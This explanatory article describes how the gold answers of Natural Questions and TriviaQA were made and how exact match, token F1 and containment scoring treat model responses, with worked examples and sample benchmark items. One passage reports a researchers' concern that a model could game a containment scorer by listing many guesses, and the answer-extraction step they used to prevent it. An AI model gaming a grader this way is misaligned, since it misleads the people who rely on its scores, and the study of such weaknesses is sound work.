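# Natural Questions and TriviaQA: how their gold answers were made and what that means for scoring language models

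## What are Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and how is a model scored on them?

Natural Questions and TriviaQA are two large collections of factual questions with stored answers. Researchers use them to estimate how much a language model knows by asking it the questions and reporting the percentage of its responses that agree with the stored answers. A gold answer is a stored answer that the scorer accepts as correct, and a benchmark's gold answers together make up its answer key. Results tables don't show how crude the comparison between responses and gold answers is, so readers need to understand it to interpret a score.

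Google released Natural Questions in 2019. Its questions are real Google searches, such as "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, took anonymised queries of eight or more words that several people had typed within a short time. They filtered out most of the queries that were not questions and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. Annotators then read the page and marked the answer if they found one. The dataset has 307,373 training questions, 7,830 development questions that anyone can test on, and 7,842 final test questions that Google keeps private.

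TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) comes from the University of Washington and is two years older than Natural Questions. Its 95,956 question-answer pairs were written by quiz enthusiasts and gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions average 14 words and combine several clues. One asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Allies' wartime attempt to capture islands in the Aegean; the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. After gathering the pairs, the team used Bing searches and Wikipedia to collect about six documents per question that contain the answer.

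People who write quiz questions know the answers, while people who type a query into Google usually don't. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, point out that this leaves hints in quiz questions that a natural query would lack. Their experiments support this. They compared a search component that learns to match questions to passages with BM25, a long-established formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. On Natural Questions, the learned search led to 33.3% correct answers, against 26.5% for BM25. On TriviaQA, BM25 was slightly ahead, with 47.1% against 45.0%, presumably because a quiz question already contains many of the words one would want to search for.

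### From reading to remembering

Both teams built their datasets for reading comprehension, which means answering a question from a supplied document. In Natural Questions, the model receives a question and a whole Wikipedia page, and must point to the answer on the page or report that there is none. Google's scorer uses labels from five annotators. If at least two marked an answer, the model must return an answer that at least one annotator marked. Otherwise, it must return nothing.

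In open-domain question answering, the model gets no document. It has to find the answer by searching a large collection, such as all of Wikipedia, or produce it from memory. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the memory-only case closed-book question answering, after exams taken without notes. They trained versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer with only the question as input. A version with around 11 billion parameters answered 35.2% of the Natural Questions questions correctly, and 51.9% of TriviaQA's development questions. Researchers now often test language models this way because it seems to isolate what the model has stored.

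Lee and colleagues created NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions that can be used without documents. They removed the Wikipedia pages, kept only the questions with short answers, and discarded any answer longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words). NQ-open has 3,610 test questions, taken from the 7,830 development questions in Natural Questions, and none that a model should decline to answer. For TriviaQA, they dropped the documents and used the larger unfiltered release, which gave 11,313 test questions. Many papers that report a score on "Natural Questions" mean NQ-open, which is also scored differently. For example, *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026), a study of systems that shorten retrieved documents before a model reads them, states that it does not use Google's document-level evaluator for NQ-open.

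The change of task affects scoring. In reading comprehension, the gold answer is a stretch of text that the model can see, so a model that finds the right place can copy the wording. A closed-book model has to choose its own wording, and it can't tell from the question about the right ventricle whether the answer key has "lungs" or "to the lungs".

### How a response gets its score

The two standard measures come from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension set from Stanford. For both, the scorer first normalises the response and the gold answers by lower-casing the text and removing punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. Exact match then gives 1 if the normalised response is identical to a normalised gold answer and 0 otherwise. A model's exact-match score is the average over all questions.

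Normalisation removes only some of the differences between equivalent answers. For the ventricle question, annotators marked "lungs", "the lungs" and "to the lungs". Normalisation makes the first two identical, but the third becomes "to lungs" and still doesn't match. It also doesn't match "7" with "seven" or "April 15" with "April 15th". The rules vary between papers too. *FlowSteer* (2026), which trains agents to design workflows, keeps hyphens inside compound words, so "Spider-Man" and "Spiderman" don't match, whereas they do under a scorer that deletes hyphens.

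Even people often fail to match each other's answers exactly. SQuAD has at least three human answers to each test question, all from readers of the same short passage. One person's answers, scored against the others', had an exact match score of 77.0%. Most mismatches were over whether to include inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

Token F1 softens the rule by giving partial credit, from 0 to 1, for shared words. Let $c$ be the number of words that the response and the gold answer have in common after normalisation, $p$ the number of words in the response and $g$ the number in the gold answer. Precision is the share of the response's words that belong to the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the response, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

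$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{p}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{c}{g}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2c}{p+g}$$

Suppose the gold answer is "Gospel of Luke" and the model responds "in the Gospel of Luke". Normalisation turns the response into "in gospel of luke", which differs from "gospel of luke", so the exact match score is 0. For token F1, the response has four words, the gold answer has three, and they share three. Precision is 3/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 6/7, or about 0.86.

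When a question has several gold answers, the scorer compares the response with each and keeps the best result. If the key also included "Gospel According to Luke", the same response would share only two words with it and score 0.5 against it, but the final score would still be 0.86.

A third rule, containment match, has become common now that models answer in sentences. It counts a response as correct if a gold answer appears anywhere in it, so it rightly accepts "in the Gospel of Luke". The following comparison shows how the three rules differ on other responses when the only gold answer is "Gospel of Luke".

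| Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel of Luke | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| in the Gospel of Luke | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Luke | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gospel of Mark | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| the Gospel of Mark or the Gospel of Luke | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

Token F1 gives the wrong gospel more credit than the bare name of the right one, because "gospel" and "of" count as much as "Luke". Containment match gives full marks to a model that hedges between two gospels. The hedging response's F1 also depends on how repeated words are counted. SQuAD and *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools, treat an answer as a bag of words, in which repetitions count. FlowSteer defines F1 using sets, in which each word counts once, so the hedging response would get 0.75.

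Containment match has looser and stricter versions too. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) scores 500 TriviaQA questions by checking whether any accepted answer occurs as a string of characters in the response, ignoring case. Under this rule, "Tirana" would count as correct if "Iran" were an accepted answer. The prompt asked for the answer alone, which reduces the risk of false matches, but responses could run to 400 tokens. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, worried that a model could exploit such a rule by listing many guesses. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to extract a single answer from each response, and looked for a gold answer only in the extracted text.

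Their results show how much the scoring method can change the same model's score. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, closed-book, scored 6.0% on Natural Questions by exact match and 30.7% by their version of containment. On TriviaQA it scored 36.5% by exact match and 60.1% by containment.

The scoring rule can also change which of two systems looks better. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested xRAG, a method that compresses a retrieved document into a single vector. When the model was given the vector for a document that belonged to a different question, its token F1 on TriviaQA still rose, from 19.38 with no document to 24.78. The effect on how often the response contained an accepted answer was statistically uncertain. Extra words lower F1 but not containment, so a model can raise its F1 just by giving shorter answers.

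### More than one gold answer

A response to a Natural Questions or TriviaQA question is usually counted as an exact match if it matches any of the stored answer strings, a practice that goes back to SQuAD's definition. Descriptions of these benchmarks often imply that each question has exactly one gold answer, and the formulas in papers encourage this idea. FlowSteer defines exact match as a comparison between the response and a single reference. Profile-Then-Reason also starts from a single reference, but adds that it accepts a match with any stored string for TriviaQA and NQ-open.

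A question in either benchmark can have one or more gold answers. In TriviaQA, if the answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, its aliases (other names for the same thing) are also accepted, while numbers and free-form phrases have a single accepted string. In Natural Questions, different annotators can give different answers to the same question. Google explains on the dataset's page that five annotators worked on each development and test question, and one on each training question. An annotator could also mark several items as the answer, such as the four names for "Who are the members of the Beatles?"

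NQ-open scores list answers more leniently than the original task does. Roberts and colleagues scored T5 both ways. Under the rule closest to Google's own, the model had to reproduce the complete list marked by any one annotator, such as all four Beatles. NQ-open accepts any single item marked by any annotator, so "Ringo Starr" alone gets full marks.

### Current use, and the weaknesses of the key

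Both sets are old by the standards of the field, but laboratories and universities still report scores on them. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, gives its 14-billion-parameter base model 74.9% on TriviaQA and 29.9% on Natural Questions, with five example questions in the prompt. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 open models closed-book on both sets and found that giving a model the first token of the gold answer eliminated between a fifth and a half of errors on answers of two tokens or more. They graded with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a response agrees with the gold answer, and used exact match and token F1 as a check. *Search From the Start* (November 2026), on small models that learn to issue search queries during their initial training, reported containment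 scores for both sets.

TriviaQA is no longer hard for strong models. Ma and Hewitt measured 90.8% for GPT-5.2 without any documents, while the best baseline that Joshi and colleagues tested in 2017 scored about 40% by exact match with documents. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.0% on Natural Questions. Some of the gap between the two datasets probably comes from harder or vaguer questions, and some may come from the answer key, because a correct response can fail to match it.

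Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 of T5's Natural Questions responses that exact match had marked wrong, and judged that 57 of them were not plain errors. In 20 of these, T5 had given a correct answer but worded it differently from the gold answer. When asked who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, T5 answered "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", the full name of the actress whom the answer key lists as "kate mulgrew". Exact match and containment match both score this response 0 because it does not contain the string "kate mulgrew", while token F1 scores it one third.

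Another 20 were correct answers that no annotator had listed. For example, the answer key for where the US launches space shuttles from lists only "florida", but T5 answered "kennedy lc39b", a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center.

The remaining 17 came from questions that nobody can answer without knowing the date or the article they refer to. For some of these, a correct answer can be newer than the gold answer. For the question of who is secretary of state for Northern Ireland, the gold answer is Karen Bradley, and T5 named James Brokenshire, who held the post before her. Bradley left in July 2019, so a model that names any of her successors now scores 0 under all three rules, while a model whose knowledge stops in 2018 gets full marks.

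## How were the gold answers of Natural Questions chosen?

Every gold answer in Natural Questions is a piece of text that an annotator highlighted on one Wikipedia page. Nobody asked the annotators to list other ways of saying the same thing. The answer key therefore uses the Wikipedia article's wording, and its completeness depends on which few people annotated the question.

### From search query to Wikipedia page

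Kwiatkowski and colleagues set the minimum length of eight words because they considered longer queries a harder test of language understanding. To pick out the questions, they kept only queries that fitted one of five patterns. Two patterns cover queries that open with a question word, such as "where does the nature conservancy get its funding" and "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s". The other three look for named entities or for phrases that name a category of thing, and they match some queries that aren't grammatical questions, such as "american comedian on have i got news for you". The team checked by hand and found that the patterns kept most real questions, except those beginning with "how to".

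They then ran each question through Google Search and gave annotators only the highest-ranked Wikipedia page to work from. The dataset includes a copy of each page, and no gold answer can be newer than that copy.

### What the annotators did

About 50 people annotated the questions, taking 80 seconds per question on average. At that pace, annotating each training question once and each development and test question five times would take roughly 8,600 hours, or about 170 hours per person.

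Each annotator worked in three steps, first judging the question before seeing the page. Under the guidelines, a question was bad if it was ambiguous or incomprehensible, rested on a clearly false assumption, asked for an opinion, or wasn't clearly a request for facts. Annotators rejected 14% of the questions at this step, according to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020), a later study of the questions that had no answer. One query that Asai and Choi class as invalid is "where is turkey commodity largely produced in our country".

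If the question was good, the annotator looked on the page for the long answer, meaning the earliest paragraph, table, list or list item with enough information to answer the question. Paragraphs make up 73% of the long answers and tables 19%. If the page had no answer, or if a reader would have to combine several paragraphs to get one, the annotator marked "no answer".

In the last step, the annotator marked a short answer inside the long one, or decided that no short answer was possible. A short answer could be an entity, a set of entities, or a "yes" or "no". Only the short answers matter for scoring language models, because they are the only answers NQ-open uses.

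| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% |
| Good question, but no passage on the page answers it | 37% |
| Long answer only | 13% |
| Long answer and a short answer, or yes/no | 36% |

A fact often appears several times in an article, but annotators were supposed to mark only the earliest passage that gave it. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, used the dataset to test systems that rank passages, and discarded everything after the marked passage because it could include correct passages that nobody had marked. Annotators also didn't always agree on which passage came first. For a question about what the filament of a light bulb is made of, they marked seven different passages about tungsten wire.

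This also affects the wording of short answers. *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (Andrews and Witteveen, 2019) lists three gold answers to "How many inches is the iphone 5s screen?", which are "4 - inch screen size", "4 in" and "4 in ( 10 cm )". An annotator would find those forms in a product article or its table of specifications. Most people would answer "4 inches", as Andrews and Witteveen's model did. They accepted that answer, although it doesn't match any of the three after normalisation.

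### How good are the annotations?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran two studies to check the annotations. For the first, they sampled 139 annotations in which someone had marked a long answer. Four of the paper's authors, who had written the guidelines, served as the experts. Each judged the items alone, and then the four met to agree on a verdict. They called an answer "correct" if this was clear beyond a reasonable doubt, and "wrong" if there was no convincing evidence for it. They used "correct but debatable" for answers that would satisfy one reasonable person but that another could reasonably object to.

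| Expert verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

The paper reports 84% precision for short answers, which is the sum of the first two rows. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the debatable answers in the middle row should count as correct. The experts considered those answers useful and of high quality, but also thought an annotator would be justified in leaving them out. Only about half of the short answers were beyond dispute. With 139 items, the sampling error on the 84% is about six points either way. The judges were also checking work done to their own instructions, which may have made them lenient.

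The short answers used for training each come from a single annotation, and if the sample is representative, about one in six is wrong. Development and test questions have five annotators each, which helps cover more of the correct answers but doesn't remove the wrong ones, because the scorer accepts any of the five annotators' answers.

For the second study, 24 more annotators labeled the same 139 items, giving 25 annotations for each. They agreed fairly well on the passage, or long answer. The most common long answer accounted for 83% of the long-answer annotations, and the top two for 96%. Short answers varied more, with the most common one accounting for 64% of annotations and the top three for 90%.

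The team also found that the original annotations were more reliable when more annotators had marked a long answer. In 122 of the 139 cases, at least 40% of the 25 annotators had marked one, and the experts accepted the original annotation in 114 of these. They accepted it in 11 of the other 17 cases.

#### Answers that the annotators missed

Both studies started from answers that someone had given, so they reveal little about answers that everybody overlooked. To look for such answers, Asai and Choi took 450 development questions that all five annotators had judged to have no answer, searched the web themselves, and sorted the questions by what had gone wrong.

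| Why there was no answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The query is too vague or isn't a question | 38% | the judds love can build a bridge album |
| A factual question, but the page doesn't answer it | 25% | when is this is us season 2 released on dvd |
| The answer needs a longer explanation | 20% | what is the difference between a bernese mountain dog and a swiss mountain dog |
| The annotators missed an answer on the page | 8% | who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day |
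| The answer requires combining several passages | 6% | how many states in india have at least one international border |
| The question rests on a false assumption | 3% | what harry potter movie came out in 2008 |

Asai and Choi took the 8% as a sign of good quality, and it is a decent result for pages that average more than a hundred paragraphs. But five people could still all miss Vivica A. Fox in the article on *Independence Day*. The 25% were ordinary factual questions whose answers were mostly outside the article that the search engine had supplied. Asai and Choi found the answers to about three quarters of them on a site other than Wikipedia, and to about another fifth in a different Wikipedia article.

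A more recent figure looks worse, but it isn't an estimate for the whole dataset. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes a method for predicting whether a passage answers a question, and examines 100 cases, half from SQuAD and half from Natural Questions, in which the method disagreed with the dataset's label. The label was wrong in 26 of them, and Natural Questions items labelled unanswerable were the worst affected. Wrong labels are bound to be more common in these cases than in the whole dataset, because a decent method will disagree with wrong labels more often than with correct ones.

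### The two-of-five rule

Google's own scoring rule has to turn five annotations, which may conflict, into one verdict. Let $a_1,\dots,a_5$ be the five annotations, any of which can be null (no answer), and let $g(a)$ be the number that are not null. A model's output $l$ gets the score

$$h(a,l)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g(a)\ge 2,\ l\neq \text{null and } l=a_j \text{ for some } j\\ 1 & \text{if } g(a)<2 \text{ and } l=\text{null}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

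The first line applies when two or more annotators found an answer, and the second when fewer did. Two in five is the same 40% as in the study with 25 annotators, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite that result as part of their reason for choosing this threshold.

A short answer counts as correct only if the model's set of text spans exactly equals the set marked by one annotator, according to the documentation of PrimeQA, an open-source toolkit that includes a version of this scorer. A span is a stretch of text at a particular place on the page, so the scorer does not normalise the text, and "lungs" and "the lungs" count as different answers.

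The threshold is softer than it looks, because it applies to five people drawn from a larger pool. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all annotators would mark an answer to some question. The probability that at least two of five do so is

$$1-(1-q)^5-5q(1-q)^4.$$

For $q=0.2$ this probability is 26%. So a question that four out of five annotators would leave blank has about a one in four chance of getting a gold answer, and these are the questions where the experts found the most mistakes. For $q=0.6$ the probability is 91%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues derive that a model does better to answer than to give no answer when $q$ is above about 0.31, provided that all the annotators who answer would give the same answer.

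#### How well people do under this rule

Kwiatkowski and colleagues summarise performance with an F1 score computed over questions. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. This score differs from token F1, which compares two answers word by word.

To measure human performance, Natural Questions set aside five of the 25 annotations as the answer key and scored a single annotator against them. On short answers, the annotator got 63.4% precision and 52.6% recall, for an F1 of 57.5%. Natural Questions then combined the other 20 annotations into a "super-annotator", which returned the most popular answer if at least eight of the 20 people had marked one, and otherwise returned nothing. The super-annotator got 79.1% precision and 72.6% recall, for an F1 of 75.7%. Google's page rounds this to 76% and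 treats it as the human upper bound.

A careful person working from the same page under the same guidelines is marked wrong on a large share of the questions, and even a vote among 20 people scores well below 100. Some of these failures are real mistakes, and others come from disagreements about where an answer starts and ends or whether the page answers the question.

Asai and Choi's experiments give some idea of how much each part contributes. ETC, a strong reading-comprehension model of the time, had a short-answer F1 of 57.4, almost the same as a single annotator. When they told the model which paragraph held the answer and whether the key had a short answer, a long one or none, its score rose to 68.3. The remaining gap to 100 must come mostly from the choice of words within the right paragraph. Two annotators agreed 78.9% of the time on whether a page holds an answer. A classifier that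 saw only the question predicted the annotators' label 72.7% of the time.

### The right ventricle, worked through

Five annotators can miss answers that a larger group would give. The question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle" had the widest spread of short answers in the study. Six of the 25 annotators marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Another six thought these answers weren't precise enough and chose longer phrases, such as one describing the blood's path through the semilunar pulmonary valve into the left and right main pulmonary arteries. The other five found no adequate short answer.

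After normalisation, that makes eight annotators for "lungs" and six for "to lungs".

Now suppose that Google had drawn five of these 25 people at random to make the answer key. There are $\binom{25}{5}=53{,}130$ ways to do that. The key lacks "lungs" if all five come from the 17 people who marked something else or nothing:

$$P(\text{no "lungs"})=\frac{\binom{17}{5}}{\binom{25}{5}}=\frac{6{,}188}{53{,}130}\approx 0.12.$$

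It lacks "to lungs" if all five come from the 19 who didn't mark that:

$$P(\text{no "to lungs"})=\frac{\binom{19}{5}}{\binom{25}{5}}=\frac{11{,}628}{53{,}130}\approx 0.22.$$

Both forms would be missing from the key in under 1% of draws, since only 11 of the 25 people chose neither, and $\binom{11}{5}/\binom{25}{5}$ is 0.009. The key would contain both forms in about 67% of draws. In nearly all the rest, it would contain only one, and a model that gave the other would get 0 under exact match instead of full marks, even though both answers show the same knowledge of the heart.

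The calculation assumes that the 25 annotators are the whole pool. If they are instead a sample from a very large pool with the same proportions, the two probabilities rise to 15% and 25%, because the chance of missing a wording that a share $s$ of annotators would choose is $(1-s)^5$. The same formula can be used to calculate the effect of the key's size for other questions.

| Share of annotators who would choose a wording | Chance that a key from one annotator lacks it | Chance that a key from five annotators lacks it |
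|---|---|---|
| 64% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% |
| 4% | 96% | 82% |

Five annotators are nearly certain to include the most popular wording of a typical answer, but a correct wording that one person in ten would choose is more likely to be missing than present. The formula only covers wordings that occur in the article, because annotators had to highlight text on the page. More annotators would not have added a correct phrase that the article never uses.

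### Conversion to NQ-open

When Lee and colleagues made NQ-open, they limited answers to five tokens, reasoning that longer ones tend to look like extracts from a text rather than standard names. They used Google's development set as their test set, so they held back a tenth of the training data for development.

The conversion kept 87,925 training questions, 29% of the original number. The 3,610 test questions are 46% of Google's development set. The development questions were probably kept more often because five annotators looked at each one, which gave it more chances of getting a short answer. Andrews and Witteveen counted 3,975 development questions with a short answer other than yes or no. If Lee and colleagues otherwise treated the data the same way, the five-token limit removed 365 of them.

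The length limit can also remove correct answers from a question that stays in the dataset. The sample entry in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for nq_open* has the question "names of the metropolitan municipalities in south africa" and seven gold answers, such as "Nelson Mandela Bay Metropolitan Municipality". South Africa has eight. The limit almost certainly removed the eighth, the City of Cape Town Metropolitan Municipality, since its name has six words and none of the seven listed has more than five. A model that gives Cape Town's full name therefore scores 0, while one that gives the full name of any of the others scores 1.

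The seven municipalities are separate gold answers, so naming one is enough, just as "Ringo Starr" is enough for the Beatles question. But exact match compares the entire response with one gold answer at a time, so a model that names all four Beatles in one sentence scores 0. The response "John Lennon, Paul McCartney, George Harrison and Ringo Starr" has a token F1 of 0.36, because only two of its nine words are in the closest gold answer.

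When an NQ-open question has several gold answers, they may be different wordings of one answer, as with "lungs" and "to the lungs", members of a list, or rival answers from annotators who understood the question differently. *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021) found that models did worse on Natural Questions items with several gold answers and better on TriviaQA items with several. After looking at examples, the paper concluded that several gold answers in Natural Questions are often a sign of an ambiguous question, while in TriviaQA they are alternative forms of the same answer.

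### What the conversion left out

NQ-open seems to have dropped the requirement that at least two annotators find an answer. Lee and colleagues describe keeping questions with short answers and don't mention a minimum number of annotators. Roberts and colleagues, who tested T5 under both sets of rules, mention the minimum only for the version that follows Google's. If NQ-open does accept questions that only one annotator in five could answer, it contains some of the least reliable items in the development set. T5's results are consistent with this. One version of the model scored 34.8 on NQ-open and 36.2 under the rule closest to Google's, even though that rule asks for complete lists, perhaps because the questions that two people could answer were clearer. The comparison is loose, though, because Roberts and colleagues trained the model differently for the two tasks.

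*What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) points out that the open version of Natural Questions also hides the page from the model, although its gold answers still rely on the page's interpretation of the question. For a question about the year in which the US hockey team won the Olympics, for example, the gold answers are 1960 and 1980 because the page was about the men's ice hockey team.

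The largest loss in NQ-open is the option of giving no answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered deciding whether to answer a core part of the task, so they kept the 51% of questions that had no long answer. NQ-open drops them all. This was hard to avoid, because whether a question counts as answerable in Natural Questions mostly depends on whether a particular page contains the answer, and a model can't know that without the page. Roberts and colleagues left out the "unanswerable" label for this reason.

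Under Google's rule, a wrong answer lowers a model's precision, while giving no answer lowers only its recall. Under exact match on NQ-open, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Two models with the same NQ-open score may differ greatly in how often they state something false.

Dropping the unanswered questions also narrows the range of facts that the test covers. A question remains only if Wikipedia ranked well in the search results and the page stated the answer in one place and in a few words. This excludes some questions that people asked Google, such as when a DVD was released or how two breeds of dog differ.

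## How were the gold answers of TriviaQA chosen?

The people who wrote TriviaQA's questions also wrote its gold answers. Joshi and colleagues copied each question from one of 14 quiz websites and used the site's answer as the gold answer. They don't mention anyone checking these answers against a reference work. Software supplied the rest of the dataset, including documents that might support each answer and a list of other names for it.

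One of the sites belongs to a pub quiz league in Derbyshire, and many questions are still written as they would be for a quiz night. One asks, "to within a year either side", when television first showed the proceedings of the House of Commons. A quizmaster would accept 1988 or 1990, but a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face lists only 1989. Another asks for the only non-European country to have hosted the Winter Olympics just once, and its gold answer is "CANADA (1988)". The writer probably meant the year as a note to the quizmaster, but it is part of the gold answer, so a plain "Canada" scores 0 under exact match.

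Some gold answers are wrong because the quiz writers made mistakes. For a question about the Christian festival 40 days after the resurrection, the gold answer is Pentecost, which falls on the fiftieth day, and "Fiftieth day" is an accepted alias. The correct answer, Ascension Day, scores 0. For a question about the dessert invented at the Hungry Monk restaurant in Sussex, the gold answer is "SUSSEX POND", a much older pudding. The restaurant invented banoffee pie. Both questions are among the first 40 in that copy, which is too small a sample to give an error rate.

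### Documents gathered after the fact

Joshi and colleagues wanted a reading-comprehension benchmark, so they had to find documents for existing questions. They searched Bing for each question without its answer and collected the top 50 results. They removed the quiz sites and any page whose address contained "trivia", "question" or "answer", then downloaded the ten highest-ranked pages that remained. They also ran each question through TAGME, a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles, and added the articles it found.

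The TriviaQA team then kept a document only if it contained the answer string. This is a form of distant supervision. Nobody marks the answer in each document, and the team assumes that a document containing the answer also supports it. This assumption can fail. For example, a page that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film directed by J. Lee Thompson contains the right answer to the question about the Aegean campaign, but a reader couldn't work out the answer from it.

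In TriviaQA, unlike in Natural Questions, the answer came first and determined which pages stayed, so the documents can't correct a wrong answer.

The filtered set has 95,956 question-answer pairs and 662,659 documents. Joshi and colleagues also released an unfiltered set of 110,495 pairs, 15% more, in which a question's documents need not contain the answer. On the project's website, they direct people working on open-domain question answering to this larger set. The filter probably removed some garbled answers, since a string like "CANADA (1988)" is unlikely to appear word for word on a web page. If so, the unfiltered set still contains them, and a closed-book model is scored against slightly worse answers than those Joshi and colleagues analysed.

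The card for Joshi and colleagues' dataset on Hugging Face lists the sizes of the different versions.

| Version | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with Wikipedia documents | 61,888 | 7,993 | 7,701 |
| Questions with web documents | 76,496 | 9,951 | 9,509 |
| Both of the above, added together | 138,384 | 17,944 | 17,210 |
| Unfiltered | 87,622 | 11,313 | 10,832 |

Lee and colleagues used the 11,313 unfiltered development questions as an open-domain test set. Many questions appear twice in the combined version because they have both kinds of document, so it has more training entries than the filtered set has questions in total. An evaluation that loads the combined version without removing duplicates counts those questions twice.

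### The alias rule

In a sample of 200 question-answer pairs, Joshi and colleagues found that about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Another 4% were numerical, such as "9 kilometres", and 3% were other phrases. The titles include common words as well as names of people and places, since Wikipedia also has articles on words such as "barber" and "soup".

The scorer accepts any alias of a Wikipedia title. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017), which tests a reading system on TriviaQA, reports an average of 16 aliases per answer, taken from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. *What's in a Name?* (2021) scored the same systems on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, first against the original gold answers and then against lists extended with aliases. Scores rose the most on TriviaQA, which the paper attributes to how many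 TriviaQA answers are entities.

The files list numbers in both digits and words, which is slightly looser than the paper's rule of one accepted string. One question in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* has the gold answers "1977" and "one thousand, nine hundred and seventy-seven", but not "nineteen seventy-seven", which is how most people would say the year. A copy of the scoring code on Code Climate, a code review service, accepts a match with any alias in the file, so both listed forms count.

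Free-form answers have no added aliases. One question asks which two countries a proposed bridge would connect, and its only gold answer is "Djibouti and Yemen". The response "Yemen and Djibouti" scores 0 under exact match and 1 under token F1, which ignores word order.

#### One alias list in detail

Athena is the answer to a question about which Greek goddess the Parthenon honoured. A second copy of the dataset on Hugging Face lists 29 aliases for this answer, some useful, such as "Pallas Athene", and some odd. The table shows how a few responses would score.

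| Response | In the alias list? | Exact match | Containment match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Pallas Athene | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Athena the virgin | yes | 1 | 1 |
| That goddess that fell out of Zeus' head | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Athena Parthenos | no | 0 | 1 |
| the goddess Athena | no | 0 | 1 |
| Minerva | no | 0 | 0 |

"Athena Parthenos" is arguably the best answer, because the Parthenon takes its name from that title. Exact match rejects it but accepts the English translation, "Athena the virgin".

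TriviaQA's alias lists look like Wikipedia redirects, which are alternative titles that take a reader to an article. Editors create redirects to help people find things, so they cover misspellings and topics without their own article. That would explain why "Gone with teh wind" is an alias of the novel and "Rain in France" is an alias of France. The misspellings do no harm, and occasionally they allow a correct response with a typo to be marked correct.

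The number of aliases depends on how many redirects a Wikipedia article has, which has little to do with how many ways people phrase the answer. Pakistan has more than 60 aliases. The question about which Old Testament book explains the festival of Purim has one gold answer, "Esther", so "Book of Esther" scores 0 under exact match. The gold answers to the question about the story of Samson and Delilah are "Judges" and "Judge (disambiguation)", the title of a Wikipedia page listing the meanings of a word, and "Book of Judges" is missing.

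Hyphens can also cause a correct response to be marked wrong. TriviaQA's files include a normalised version of each alias, in which a space replaces the hyphen, so "Pallas-athena" becomes "pallas athena". The SQuAD scorer instead deletes the hyphen, producing "pallasathena". If someone normalises a model's response in SQuAD's way and compares it with the normalised aliases in the files, "Pallas-Athena" scores 0, even though it is in the alias list.

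### How often the key is right

Joshi and colleagues asked one person to answer 986 questions from the Wikipedia set and 1,345 from the web set, using the documents. They told the annotator to answer if the document contained the minimum facts needed, and otherwise to abstain. The document did not have to support every clue in the question. For example, one question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City. A document that names Brigham Young as the city's founder is enough.

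The annotator's answers agreed with the key on about 80% of the Wikipedia questions and 75% of the web questions. Joshi and colleagues use these figures as the human baseline and as evidence that distant supervision mostly works. The figures don't measure how often the key is correct. An answer could disagree with the key because the document lacked the facts, the annotator misread something, the key was wrong, or the key worded the right answer differently. Missing facts were probably the most common reason, but the figures don't show how often each one applied.

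The team kept the questions the annotator answered correctly as a "verified" set. This set is cleaner, and BiDAF, the better of the two systems the team trained, scored 44.9% by exact match on the verified Wikipedia test questions, against 40.3% on all the Wikipedia test questions. But the procedure discards any question on which a careful reader disagreed with the key, so the verified set can't show how often the key is wrong.

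In a second check, which is more informative about the answer key, Joshi and colleagues used the Wikipedia documents to manually review 100 development questions that BiDAF had got wrong.

| What they found | Number of the 100 errors |
|---|---|
| No document had the evidence | 19 |
| The response was partly correct | 12 |
| The key was wrong | 3 |
| The response was a valid answer missing from the key | 3 |

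The remaining 63 were system errors, such as picking a similar name from the same page. One partly correct response was "Napoleonic", where the key had "Napoleonic Wars". Its token F1 score is 0.67.

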